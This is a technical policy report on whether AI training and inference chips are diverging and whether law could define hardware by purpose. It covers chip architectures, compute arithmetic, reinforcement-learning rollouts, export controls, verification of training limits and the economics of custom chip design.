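# Whether AI training chips will diverge from GPUs, and whether the law could divide hardware by purpose

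## The chips in question and the three lines a law could draw

An AI chip is a processor that performs large amounts of neural network arithmetic quickly. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products. An ordinary computer's central processor (CPU) can do this too, but slowly, because it works through its instructions a few at a time. Companies that build large AI models therefore fill data centres with other hardware, which has become more specialised over the past decade. In 2026 it ranges from graphics processors, which can also draw video games, to chips with one language model permanently wired into their circuits.

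Governments have a reason to care which kind of chip a company buys. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, take thousands of chips to train. Chips are physical goods made in a small number of factories, so a state can count them and attach conditions to their sale. Several proposals would use this fact to limit or halt the training of more powerful models, but they all have to avoid covering ordinary computers, since hardly anyone wants to license laptops. If the hardware that trains frontier models became a distinct kind of object, a legislature could regulate it and leave other computers alone. Whether chips are separating in this way depends on engineering and cost, and even a clean split in the market would not guarantee a usable legal definition.

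### What each chip can be programmed to do

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, places processors on a spectrum from general to specialised. CPUs are the most general, followed by graphics processing units (GPUs), then field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, and finally application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), designed for one class of task.

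A GPU is a programmable processor that does thousands of small calculations in parallel, which is useful first for graphics and now also for neural networks. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the same Nvidia GPU trains models, runs them, renders graphics and carries out scientific simulations. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has meanwhile tailored its data-centre products more closely to AI. Peake writes that its P100 of 2016 was the first GPU designed explicitly for deep learning, and that the V100 a year later added circuits that only multiply matrices. The word "GPU" therefore covers both a gamer's graphics card and the H100, a data-centre product of 2022 that many proposals use as their unit of computing power. Most of the AI chips under US export controls are GPUs, according to IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, so a law that exempted "GPUs"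 would exempt most of the chips it was meant to cover.

Custom AI chips leave out graphics functions. The best known is Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, which Google began using internally in 2015. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the TPU as built for narrower tasks and therefore potentially faster and more efficient at training or running AI models. Peake cites figures for the first TPU of 29 times the throughput of a CPU on neural-network work and 80 times the energy efficiency, but these don't show how it compares with a GPU. Amazon's counterpart is Trainium, which despite its name is not only for training. Amazon, which has an interest in the claim, says the AI company Anthropic uses more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models.

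TPUs and Trainium are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), but they can run many different models. The term misleads people because "application-specific" describes what engineers designed the chip for, not everything it can do. A TPU reads a program and a set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from memory, so with a different program and weights it can run a different model, including one invented after the chip was made.

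A single-model chip can run only one model, because its maker builds the weights into the circuits. The start-up Taalas makes chips of this kind. To offer a different model, it has to manufacture a different chip, which customers must then buy. *AI baked into silicon* reports that only two of about 100 metal layers need to change and that the new chip can be ready in roughly two months. Engineers would call both the TPU and the Taalas chip ASICs, but they are very different for a regulator because only the TPU can train a frontier model.

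### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces the weights. The computer feeds a batch of text through the model and compares the model's predictions with the real text. It then works backwards through every layer to find how much each weight contributed to the error, shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with the next batch. Training a frontier model takes around 10<sup>25</sup> multiply-and-add steps by Peake's figure, spread over thousands of linked chips for weeks or months.

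Inference means running the finished model without changing its weights. The chip reads the user's prompt and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but there are a great many answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that for a widely used system, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A market that large makes it worth designing chips for inference alone.

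Training and inference put the most load on different parts of a chip, and inference-only designs exploit this difference. But both consist of the same elementary arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this as the basic reason an inspector finds it hard to tell the two apart by watching a chip at work.

### Three places to draw the line

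The most familiar line separates AI chips from graphics chips and general processors. People want this line mainly to avoid burdening those who use other hardware. Scher and Thiergart would exclude as much hardware as possible from monitoring at the outset, partly so that home computer owners never have to deal with an inspector. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, takes the same approach. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that targets data-centre GPUs and explicitly excludes consumer hardware.

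Plan A is a more ambitious scheme that depends on this line. It is the programme in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. Critics called its chip rules a surveillance state. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would fall on chip factories, large buyers and data centres. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody owns one unintentionally, and the AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Plan A would cap the output of consumer hardware, or have makers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, only if that output were heading for about twice its present level.

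Some readers of Astral Codex Ten were not reassured. One pointed out that AI and graphics are both linear algebra, and asked how anyone would forbid a chip from doing AI while allowing it to do graphics. Another worried less about laptops than about the powerful workstation he runs at home on second-hand server parts. His worry is closer to the hard cases. A law could exempt gamers fairly easily, because gaming cards and data-centre GPUs are separate products at very different prices. Scientists are harder to exempt, because the data-centre GPU that runs a climate or protein simulation may be the same product that trains a chatbot.

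Another line would separate AI chips that can train models from those that can only run finished ones. It appeals to people who want to slow the frontier without switching off the services that businesses depend on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) develops this aim most fully. Its draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, put runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision, and let people keep using existing models. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility, where inspectors would first establish whether the chips were training or only running models. If the chips could not train, inspectors would have their answer immediately, which is why Scher and Thiergart list inference-only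 chips among the things governments should start developing early.

The same distinction appears in debates over trade policy. The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia made for China, strong at inference but limited in raw computing speed. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* gives what he considers the best argument for selling it, though he does not quite endorse the sale. The argument is that the controls exist to keep China from building frontier models, and the H20 by itself does not enable that. IFP's *The H20 Problem* answers that developers now use inference chips to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens the successful attempts. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* goes further and treats inference capacity as a main determinant of how fast AI advances.

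That dispute matters for more than one chip. A legal line between training and inference is useful only as long as the danger comes from training and training can't rely too heavily on the hardware the law leaves unrestricted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the first condition, writing that governments must also control inference if someone has already trained a model that can do catastrophic harm when run.

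The third line would separate programmable chips from single-model chips, and it would appeal most to whoever has to verify a pause. If the permitted chips are programmable, an inspector who finds a data centre full of them still has to find out what they are running. Scher and Thiergart review the available methods. Inspectors could read the code, or re-run samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but both methods expose secrets that governments may guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Measuring power draw and network traffic from outside would expose fewer secrets, but a determined state could probably fake the readings. Scher and Thiergart also describe an "allow list", under which an international authority would approve specific code, such as the code for running one named model on one named type of server, and secure hardware would refuse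 to run anything else.

A single-model chip would reach much the same result with no code to approve. The inspector would need to know which model the chip contains, but what the chip was doing would then hardly matter for this purpose, though people can misuse a permitted model. The AI chip designs that Peake lists as having won real deployment so far are GPUs, TPUs, Trainium, and the chips of Cerebras and Groq, all of which are programmable. A rule that favoured single-model chips would therefore, for now, disfavour nearly all existing AI chips.

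The second and third lines also depend on the first. Every laptop is programmable, and most can train a small model overnight. A statute that restricted "programmable chips" or "chips capable of training" would therefore cover ordinary home and office computers unless it first defined which processors count as AI chips.

### What would make a line enforceable

Four requirements decide whether any of these lines could work as law.

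An official, or a laboratory acting for one, must be able to measure the relevant property before the chip is sold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends training compute as a legal trigger partly because it is objective, quantifiable and possible to estimate before training starts. A chip definition needs the same qualities, and the maker's stated purpose has none of them, as the name Trainium shows. Testing itself does not seem to be an obstacle. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government began in January 2026 to require chipmakers to submit chips to outside laboratories, which confirm that performance does not exceed the reported level.

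The definition must also sort real chips correctly. It could catch hardware that poses no risk or miss hardware that does. As an example of the second error, IAPS notes that some consumer GPUs suit compute-intensive AI work yet remain largely exempt from US export controls. A law can sort chips correctly even if there is no natural gap between the classes. One reader of Astral Codex Ten defended arbitrary thresholds by citing the US limit on rodent hairs in apple butter, which allows an average of three per 100 grams but not four. Another replied that nobody pays extra for more hair. Because chip buyers pay extra for more performance, chipmakers have a strong incentive to design chips that fall just under a limit.

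This is why the law needs a line that makers cannot cheaply design around. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counts more than a million accelerators made for China that skirted the US limits and shipped legally, including Nvidia's H20 and products from AMD and Intel. A legislator can set the threshold low enough to leave a margin of safety, but doing so catches more gamers and scientists, which is the error the first line is meant to avoid.

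Lastly, owners must not be able to cheaply convert a chip from unrestricted to restricted use. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 blog post whose author used Amazon's inference chip, Inferentia, for training. Some other inference chips lack the operations needed for the backward pass of training, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a skilled adversary could approximate those operations or run them on other chips. The amount of protection needed therefore depends on who is trying to evade the law. A company's employees may report it, and a large loss of efficiency would hurt its budget, whereas a state might accept a training run that takes twice as long.

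This last requirement is hard to reconcile with the demand for measurement before sale. A laboratory can measure how fast a chip multiplies matrices in an afternoon, but certifying that a chip cannot train means predicting what software not yet written will do, including software that people would write to defeat the restriction. For this reason Scher and Thiergart, who would like such chips to exist, concede that making them "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible".

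## How training and inference load a chip differently

To make a chip that serves models well but trains them badly, a designer would have to find something that training needs and inference can do without. The candidates are arithmetic, memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units), the interconnect between chips, and the number formats the chip supports. Simple formulas show how much of each a job needs. This section applies them to a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. The model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters.

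### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips multiply a batch of text, coded as numbers, by the weights of each layer in turn. This takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The chips also store most layers' intermediate results, called activations, for reuse in the next stage.

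The backward pass does two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One produces the gradients, which measure each weight's contribution to the error. The other works out how much the layer's inputs contributed to the error, so that the calculation can continue one layer further back. Together they add about 4 operations per parameter per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook by engineers at Google DeepMind, derives the totals:

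*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

*inference operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens*

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Attention accounts for most of the arithmetic only when texts are very long. For the example model, the rule gives 420 billion operations per training token, so a developer would reach the 10<sup>24</sup>-operation ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

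Both passes keep the arithmetic units busy without straining memory bandwidth, because a chip can apply each weight it fetches to thousands of tokens at once. But they need a lot of memory. In the textbook's example, a model with 64 layers that trains on 4 million tokens per step would have to save 84 terabytes (TB) of activations. Developers usually discard most of these and recompute them during the backward pass. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) puts the extra computation at 33 percent. Most of the multiplication uses 16-bit numbers, though NVIDIA also advertises the H100's 8-bit circuits for training.

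Next, the chips exchange gradients. One copy of the model would take far too long to process trillions of tokens, so developers run many copies, each on its own group of chips with its own share of the batch. The copies must average their gradients before any of them can update its weights, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of communication between chips. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which each of N copies sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradients, or nearly twice their size when N is large. At 16 bits, the example model's gradients take up 140 gigabytes (GB), so each copy sends almost 280 GB at every step.

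Chips can hide the delay from this traffic by calculating while they send data. The performance of a whole cluster depends on how well they do this, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* in *How To Scale Your Model*. If the links between chips are too slow, the chips can't hide the delay and have to wait for data. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used an existing method to split each layer of a 40-billion-parameter model between two servers, the GPUs ran at less than 5 percent of their peak speed.

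The step ends with the weight update. Adam, the usual algorithm, adjusts each weight using two running averages, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It stores both averages as 32-bit numbers, along with a master copy of the weights, because many small corrections would be lost to rounding at 16 bits. The update takes only a few operations per weight once per step, but the chips need enough memory to hold both averages and the master copy.

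| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| **Total training state** | **16** | **1,120 GB** |
| Weights for serving, 8-bit | 1 | 70 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. The training state for a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 14 H100s, not counting activations, whereas the finished model fits on one at 8 bits per weight. It takes up 70 GB at that precision and 35 GB at 4 bits.

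### Prefill, decode and idle arithmetic

Inference runs only the forward pass, so it needs much less memory for a model of the same size. *All About Transformer Inference*, from How To Scale Your Model, estimates that training a model with 13 billion parameters might take 140 GB for parameters and optimiser state and another 2.5 TB for activations. Inference takes 26 GB for parameters at 16 bits, and its activations are negligible. Unlike training, inference also needs memory for a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

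In the prefill stage, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and fills this cache. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), by Ma and Patterson of Google, describes prefill as similar to training, since the chip again applies each weight to many tokens together. In the decode stage, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip must go through all the weights again for every token.

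Engineers capture the difference with a quantity called arithmetic intensity, which How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* defines for a job and sets against a matching ratio for the chip:

*arithmetic intensity of a job = operations performed ÷ bytes moved*

*ratio of a chip = peak operations per second ÷ memory bandwidth in bytes per second*

If the job's intensity is higher than the chip's ratio, arithmetic speed limits the job and the chip is "compute-bound". If it is lower, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory, and the chip is "memory-bound".

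NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes a mode for models in which half the weights are zero. Deployed language models don't use this mode, so the realistic peak is 1,979 trillion. Dividing that by the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second gives about 590 operations per byte, or half that at 16 bits. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate 584 for NVIDIA's newer B200 and 626 for Google's seventh-generation TPU, so leaving out graphics functions, as the TPU does, has not changed the balance between computing speed and memory bandwidth.

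Training easily exceeds this threshold. With 16-bit numbers, the intensity of a matrix multiplication roughly equals the number of tokens that share the weights. In the textbook's example, 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens are spread over 128 GPUs. Each GPU therefore processes about 16,000 tokens, while an H100 needs around 300 to be compute-bound. A prompt of several hundred tokens is also enough to make prefill compute-bound.

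Decoding for a single user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. To produce one token from the example model at 8 bits, an H100 reads 70 GB of weights and performs 140 billion operations, or 2 per byte. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are in use about 0.3 percent of the time. The user gets at most 48 tokens per second, and a chip with ten times the arithmetic throughput and the same memory bandwidth would be no faster.

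Real chips can do worse than the formula. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that in single-user decoding on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the H100 reached only 27 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower GPU, reached 81 percent. A larger model would probably use the H100's bandwidth better, but 48 tokens per second is still a ceiling.

Batching narrows the gap by decoding for many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from every user, so decoding for 100 users takes 200 operations per byte of weights. About 295 users would bring the example model up to the H100's ratio. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, Yuan and Long put the number of users needed at 148.

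The key-value cache limits how much batching helps, because each user has a separate one. Suppose the model has 80 layers and, in each layer, 8 sets of keys and values with 128 numbers apiece. At 8 bits, a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 1.3 GB. One H100 has 10 GB left beside the weights, enough for seven users. Eight linked H100s would have room for more than 400, but with 295 users they would read nearly 400 GB of caches per step on top of the 70 GB of weights. By the textbook's formula for step time, the arithmetic units would then be in use about 15 percent of the time. Output per chip would be roughly 45 times that of the single-user case, but utilization would still be well below what training achieves. ChinaTalk gives typical utilization figures of about 10 percent when generating tokens and 30 to 50 percent in training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026)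 points out that bigger batches don't solve this, because every added user brings another cache to read.

Many frontier models are harder still to batch. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256, so each expert processes one thirty-second of the tokens on average, and Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 would need about 4,700 users instead of 148. They report that an eight-GPU server running this model uses 0.6 percent of its arithmetic capacity, while DeepSeek's own system, which spreads the experts over 144 GPUs, reaches 20 or 25 percent. Yuan and Long are arguing for a particular decode chip, which is a reason to be careful with their cost comparisons, but the 0.6 percent figure follows directly from the throughput they cite.

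When a model is spread over many chips, inference needs an interconnect too. Training needs bandwidth because it sends large blocks of gradients, while decode sends small messages very often, and the delay on each one matters more than the volume. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* likewise finds that this delay, not bandwidth, dominates network time when a model generates quickly.

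### What a designer can leave out

A chip for decoding can therefore do without a good deal of what training uses. Very few of the possible cuts make training impossible.

| Cut | Why inference can spare it | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Most arithmetic units | Decode leaves them idle | Slower, roughly in proportion |
| Large on-chip caches | Decode uses each weight briefly and moves on | Slower |
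| Memory for gradients and optimiser state | Serving needs only the weights and the key-value cache | Slower, since the state has to go elsewhere |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Serving works at 16 bits or fewer | Slightly slower, since another processor can do the update |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Decode sends small messages | Much slower for large models |
| Operations used only in the backward pass | Serving has no backward pass | Slower if software can replace them, otherwise prevented |
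| The ability to change weights | A finished model's weights stay fixed | Prevented |

Arithmetic capacity is the obvious thing to cut from a decode chip. *SPAD* (2025) describes simulations of many possible decode chips, in which large arithmetic arrays brought only marginal gains and small caches were sufficient. Nvidia's H20 has less arithmetic capacity than the H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth, and its peak token rate is 20 percent higher than the H100's, according to ChinaTalk.

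How much such a cut hinders training depends on its size. Skymizer's HTX-301, the decode chip that Yuan and Long favour, performs 3.68 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100. An eight-chip card costs about $19,000, and matching the arithmetic of one H100 would take 34 cards, or roughly $650,000 of hardware instead of $40,000 for the H100. This estimate excludes any losses from linking the cards and assumes that someone could write the training software. A company would not pay this much, but a government with no other hardware might consider it for a smaller model.

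A provider that buys chips for decode still has to process prompts, which is the prefill stage. Ma and Patterson note that prefill and decode often run on separate servers, so the data centre also needs chips with the arithmetic capacity that the decode chips lack. Prefill is the same kind of computation as the forward pass of a training step, and hardware that does it well has much of what training needs. A data centre used only for inference could therefore contain many chips that are good at training.

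Designers can also improve decoding without cutting a chip's other capabilities. Meta's MTIA 450 has twice the memory bandwidth of its MTIA 400 and slightly more 8-bit arithmetic, according to *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* in Tom's Hardware. The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth falls from about 650 to 380, and Meta still lists training as a secondary use.

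Too little memory is a weak obstacle to training, because developers can divide the training state among chips. Rajbhandari and colleagues gave each chip a different slice of the weights, gradients and averages instead of a full set. They calculate that a trillion-parameter model's 16 TB of state, split across 1,024 GPUs, takes up 16 GB on each, and that the full version of the method adds 50 percent to the traffic between chips. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes software that moves state off the chips to the host computer's memory or to solid-state drives. Only an extreme shortage of memory makes training much harder. The version of Groq's chip that Yuan and Long analyse has only 230 megabytes of memory, all of it on-chip SRAM, so the 70-billion-parameter model's training state would need nearly 4,900 chips.

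Removing 32-bit arithmetic would hinder training even less. Only the weight update really needs it, and *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) explains how the host's CPU can do the update while the GPU continues with the rest. Removing 16-bit arithmetic as well would hinder training more, but the H100's 8-bit training mode suggests that training would still be possible.

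Slow links probably damage a large training run more than any other cut that leaves training possible. But the figure of less than 5 percent of peak for the 40-billion-parameter model came from one way of dividing the work. With their new method, Rajbhandari and colleagues trained 100-billion-parameter models on 400 GPUs of the same type at more than 38 trillion operations per second each, up from about 5 trillion, a roughly sevenfold gain from better software. A designer also cannot remove the links entirely, because large mixture-of-experts models need them for serving.

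The backward pass uses the same matrix multiplication as the forward pass, with the rows and columns of one matrix swapped, so a designer can't remove that operation from an inference chip. A designer can omit support for the smaller calculations around it, such as the derivatives of the functions between layers. Scher and Thiergart expect a skilled adversary to get around these omissions by approximating the calculations or using other chips.

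The remaining difference is that training has to change the weights. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory beside the processor, which would give ten times the capacity of HBM. Flash wears out when it is rewritten repeatedly. That hardly matters for a finished model, but training rewrites every weight at every step, and a run of 2.4 trillion tokens at 4 million per step has 600,000 steps. However, their design still needs ordinary memory for the key-value cache, and a developer could keep the changing weights there. Training becomes impossible only if the arithmetic circuits can't use any weights except those built into them, as in a single-model chip.

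### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to reason, adds a stage before the training steps described so far. The model writes several attempts at each task, known as rollouts, and a checker scores them, for instance by running the code or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. The chips then run the forward and backward passes, and the updated model writes the next set of attempts.

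Generating rollouts consists of prefill and decode. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) notes that developers do this with the same software that serves customers. It cites earlier measurements in which this stage took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of training-step time. In the paper's own test, the share was 49 percent with shorter answers typical of a commercial service, and 58 percent on a version with longer reasoning.

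Differences in answer length explain much of the spread. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 percent for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 percent when the limit was 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a lower figure of 70 percent at the same 16,000-token limit. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65 percent across four algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50 percent.

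The share of time spent on generation can change within a single run. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. In a short first stage, generation took 37 percent of the time for the smaller model and 23 percent for the larger. In the long second stage, it took 81 and 87 percent, partly because other chips were idle while a few answers reached the 16,384-token limit. None of these measurements comes from a frontier developer, and the shares are highest in synchronous systems like these, which halt training until the last answer is complete. Still, frontier models also write long answers, so generation seems likely to take more than half the time for them.

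These are shares of time, and generation's share of operations can be much smaller. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every attempt. It takes most of the time because decode uses the chips inefficiently. Generation's share of operations rises when developers discard attempts, which they often do because the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. If they keep one attempt in four, generation makes up 57 percent of the operations. A rule that counts operations would therefore measure the same run quite differently from one that counts chips.

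Chips that only generate rollouts need no gradients, no optimiser state and no backward pass. But Gholipour and colleagues point out that, unlike in ordinary serving, the probabilities these chips assign to each token must agree with those the training chips compute, or the update goes wrong without anyone noticing. The rollout chips also need new weights after each update, but this puts little load on the links. According to *SortedRL*, generating the attempts for one step of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 15 to 20 minutes. If the 70-billion-parameter example took 15 minutes, sending its 70 GB of weights to one group of rollout chips over that time would require less than one gigabit per second, which an ordinary office network can carry. The attempts would then come from slightly outdated weights, which developers already accept and correct for in some systems.

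A developer could therefore run the updates on a modest number of training chips and the generation on a much larger number of inference chips, possibly in a different building. Any programmable inference chip with enough memory would work. A single-model chip would not, because its weights would be out of date after the first update. It could still generate practice problems and worked answers to train another model.

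## When designing a custom AI chip pays

A company that uses enough computing power can design its own AI chip instead of buying GPUs. It pays a large sum before the first chip exists and recovers it later if the chip does the same work more cheaply. A developer that already has one custom chip faces the same calculation when it considers a second one for inference alone, so these costs also affect how far training and inference hardware will separate.

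### What a design costs

Engineers first describe the circuit in code, then turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires. Checking the design before manufacture, known as verification, can take up to 70 percent of the effort, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. The company pays for design software and licenses ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms. It then sends the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the patterned plates it uses to print the circuit onto silicon. Meanwhile, programmers write the software that lets models run on the chip.

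*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that a set of masks cost $65,000 for the old 250-nanometre manufacturing process and $5.7 million for the newer 16-nanometre one, which fits more transistors on a chip. Masks can make up 90 percent of the design cost of a Bitcoin-mining chip, which repeats one small circuit many times. An AI processor has much more to design and program, so engineers' time accounts for most of its design cost.

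The best-known estimates for newer processes come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). It estimates that a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. IBS assumes a company that starts with no designs or code of its own, but Shilov points out that established chipmakers reuse both, while start-ups license what they can. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* likewise describes the IBS figures as maximum costs.

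IBS has also lowered its estimates as processes matured. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* compares IBS charts from 2014 and 2018, in which the estimate for a 16- or 14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million to $106 million, and the estimate for a 28-nanometre chip fell from $85 million to $51 million. In 2018 IBS put a 5-nanometre chip at $542 million. Semiconductor Engineering applies a similar discount to that estimate and gets about $280 million, though the two past discounts would give a range of $185 million to $325 million.

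Few companies publish their actual development costs. Semiconductor Engineering cites Innovium, a networking chip maker that had raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021. Innovium had therefore spent roughly $257 million of investors' money over three generations of chips.

Estimates for AI chips differ even more. Etched, a start-up whose chip runs only transformers (the type of model behind nearly all chatbots), puts a chip project at $50 million to $100 million. Industry experts told Reuters that one version of a chip like OpenAI's could cost as much as $500 million, and that software and supporting hardware might double that cost, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*. OODAloop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* reports that a single tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars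 and takes about six months. If the chip is faulty, the company has to pay for new masks. Intel's Ice Lake server processor needed many such revisions, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022).

So $500 million is a reasonable estimate for a leading-edge AI chip, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a simple chip might cost a tenth as much.

### What the buyer saves

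The price of a GPU includes the vendor's profit. Nvidia's GPUs are "merchant" chips, which are made for sale to other companies. A company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's margin, but it usually pays a partner such as Broadcom to help turn the design into a product. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, describe Broadcom's margins as lower than Nvidia's, though still high. Jalapeño is the inference chip that OpenAI unveiled in June 2026.

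A cheaper chip reduces only part of the cost of running a workload. Suppose chips make up 60 percent of that cost, and power, buildings and networking make up the rest. If a custom chip does the same work for half the GPU's price, the total cost falls by 30 percent.

The custom chip can also leave out circuits that the workload doesn't use. Etched calculates that only 3.3 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors multiply matrices, and concludes that a chip built only for transformer models could fit many more multipliers. That figure overstates the waste, because a custom chip also needs many of the other transistors to hold data and deliver it to the multipliers. More multipliers would also do little to speed up decoding, which already leaves most of them idle. Etched replies that a server can process one user's prompt while decoding for many others, which keeps the multipliers busy.

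A custom chip can also save power. Shan and colleagues explain that OpenAI designed Jalapeño for output per watt because electricity supply limits its data centres more than money or floor space does. In OpenAI's tests, an earlier version of the chip produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public results for Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU. The specifications alone show at most a modest advantage. A revised Jalapeño, still at the factory in August 2026, should perform 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 19 trillion per watt. One Rubin compute die performs 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion per watt. Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's test results to a simpler memory system, which wastes less power and lets the chip work closer to its peak speed.

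A developer with a fixed power supply gains more from this than a lower electricity bill, since it can sell the extra tokens.

### The break-even point

Let S be what a company would spend each year to run a workload on merchant chips, including power and buildings, and let T be the number of years the chips stay in use. The merchant option costs S × T. If a custom chip does the same work for a fraction r of that cost, the company pays r × S × T plus the design cost, D. The custom chip is cheaper when D + r × S × T is less than S × T, or:

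*D < (1 − r) × S × T*

With a design cost of $500 million, a cost ratio of 0.7 as in the example above, and a useful life of three years, the company breaks even if it would otherwise spend about $556 million a year on the workload. Over three years that is $1.67 billion, enough to buy 42,000 H100s at $40,000 each if none of it went on power or buildings. The table gives the yearly spending needed to break even under other assumptions, all with a three-year life.

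| Cost ratio, r | Design cost $100 million | Design cost $500 million | Design cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $67 million | $333 million | $667 million |
| 0.7 | $111 million | $556 million | $1.1 billion |
| 0.9 | $333 million | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |

The largest AI companies spend far more than any figure in the table. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion, and the cost of a single Amazon campus that runs Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at $11 billion. Capital spending is not quite the same as S, because it includes buildings that outlast several generations of chips and excludes electricity. Still, $556 million is less than half a percent of Meta's budget. At this scale the uncertainty about design cost hardly matters. The cost ratio matters much more, because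 a chip that is no cheaper than a GPU never recovers its design cost, however much the company spends.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that already trains and serves its models on one custom chip and could design a second for inference only. The second design pays if D is less than the further reduction in r, times inference spending, times T. If inference would cost $10 billion a year on GPUs, a $500 million design needs to lower r by only 0.017, for example from 0.7 to 0.683. On cost alone, the largest developers could therefore afford separate chips for training and inference even if the inference chip were only slightly better at inference. Etched similarly argues that a 1 percent improvement would justify a custom chip for a model that costs more than $10 billion to run.

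### The two-for-two rule

*ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) studied data centres full of chips designed for one computation. Its rule of thumb is that designing a new chip is likely to save money if a year of running the computation on existing hardware costs at least twice as much as designing the chip, and the chip would at least halve the cost of each unit of work.

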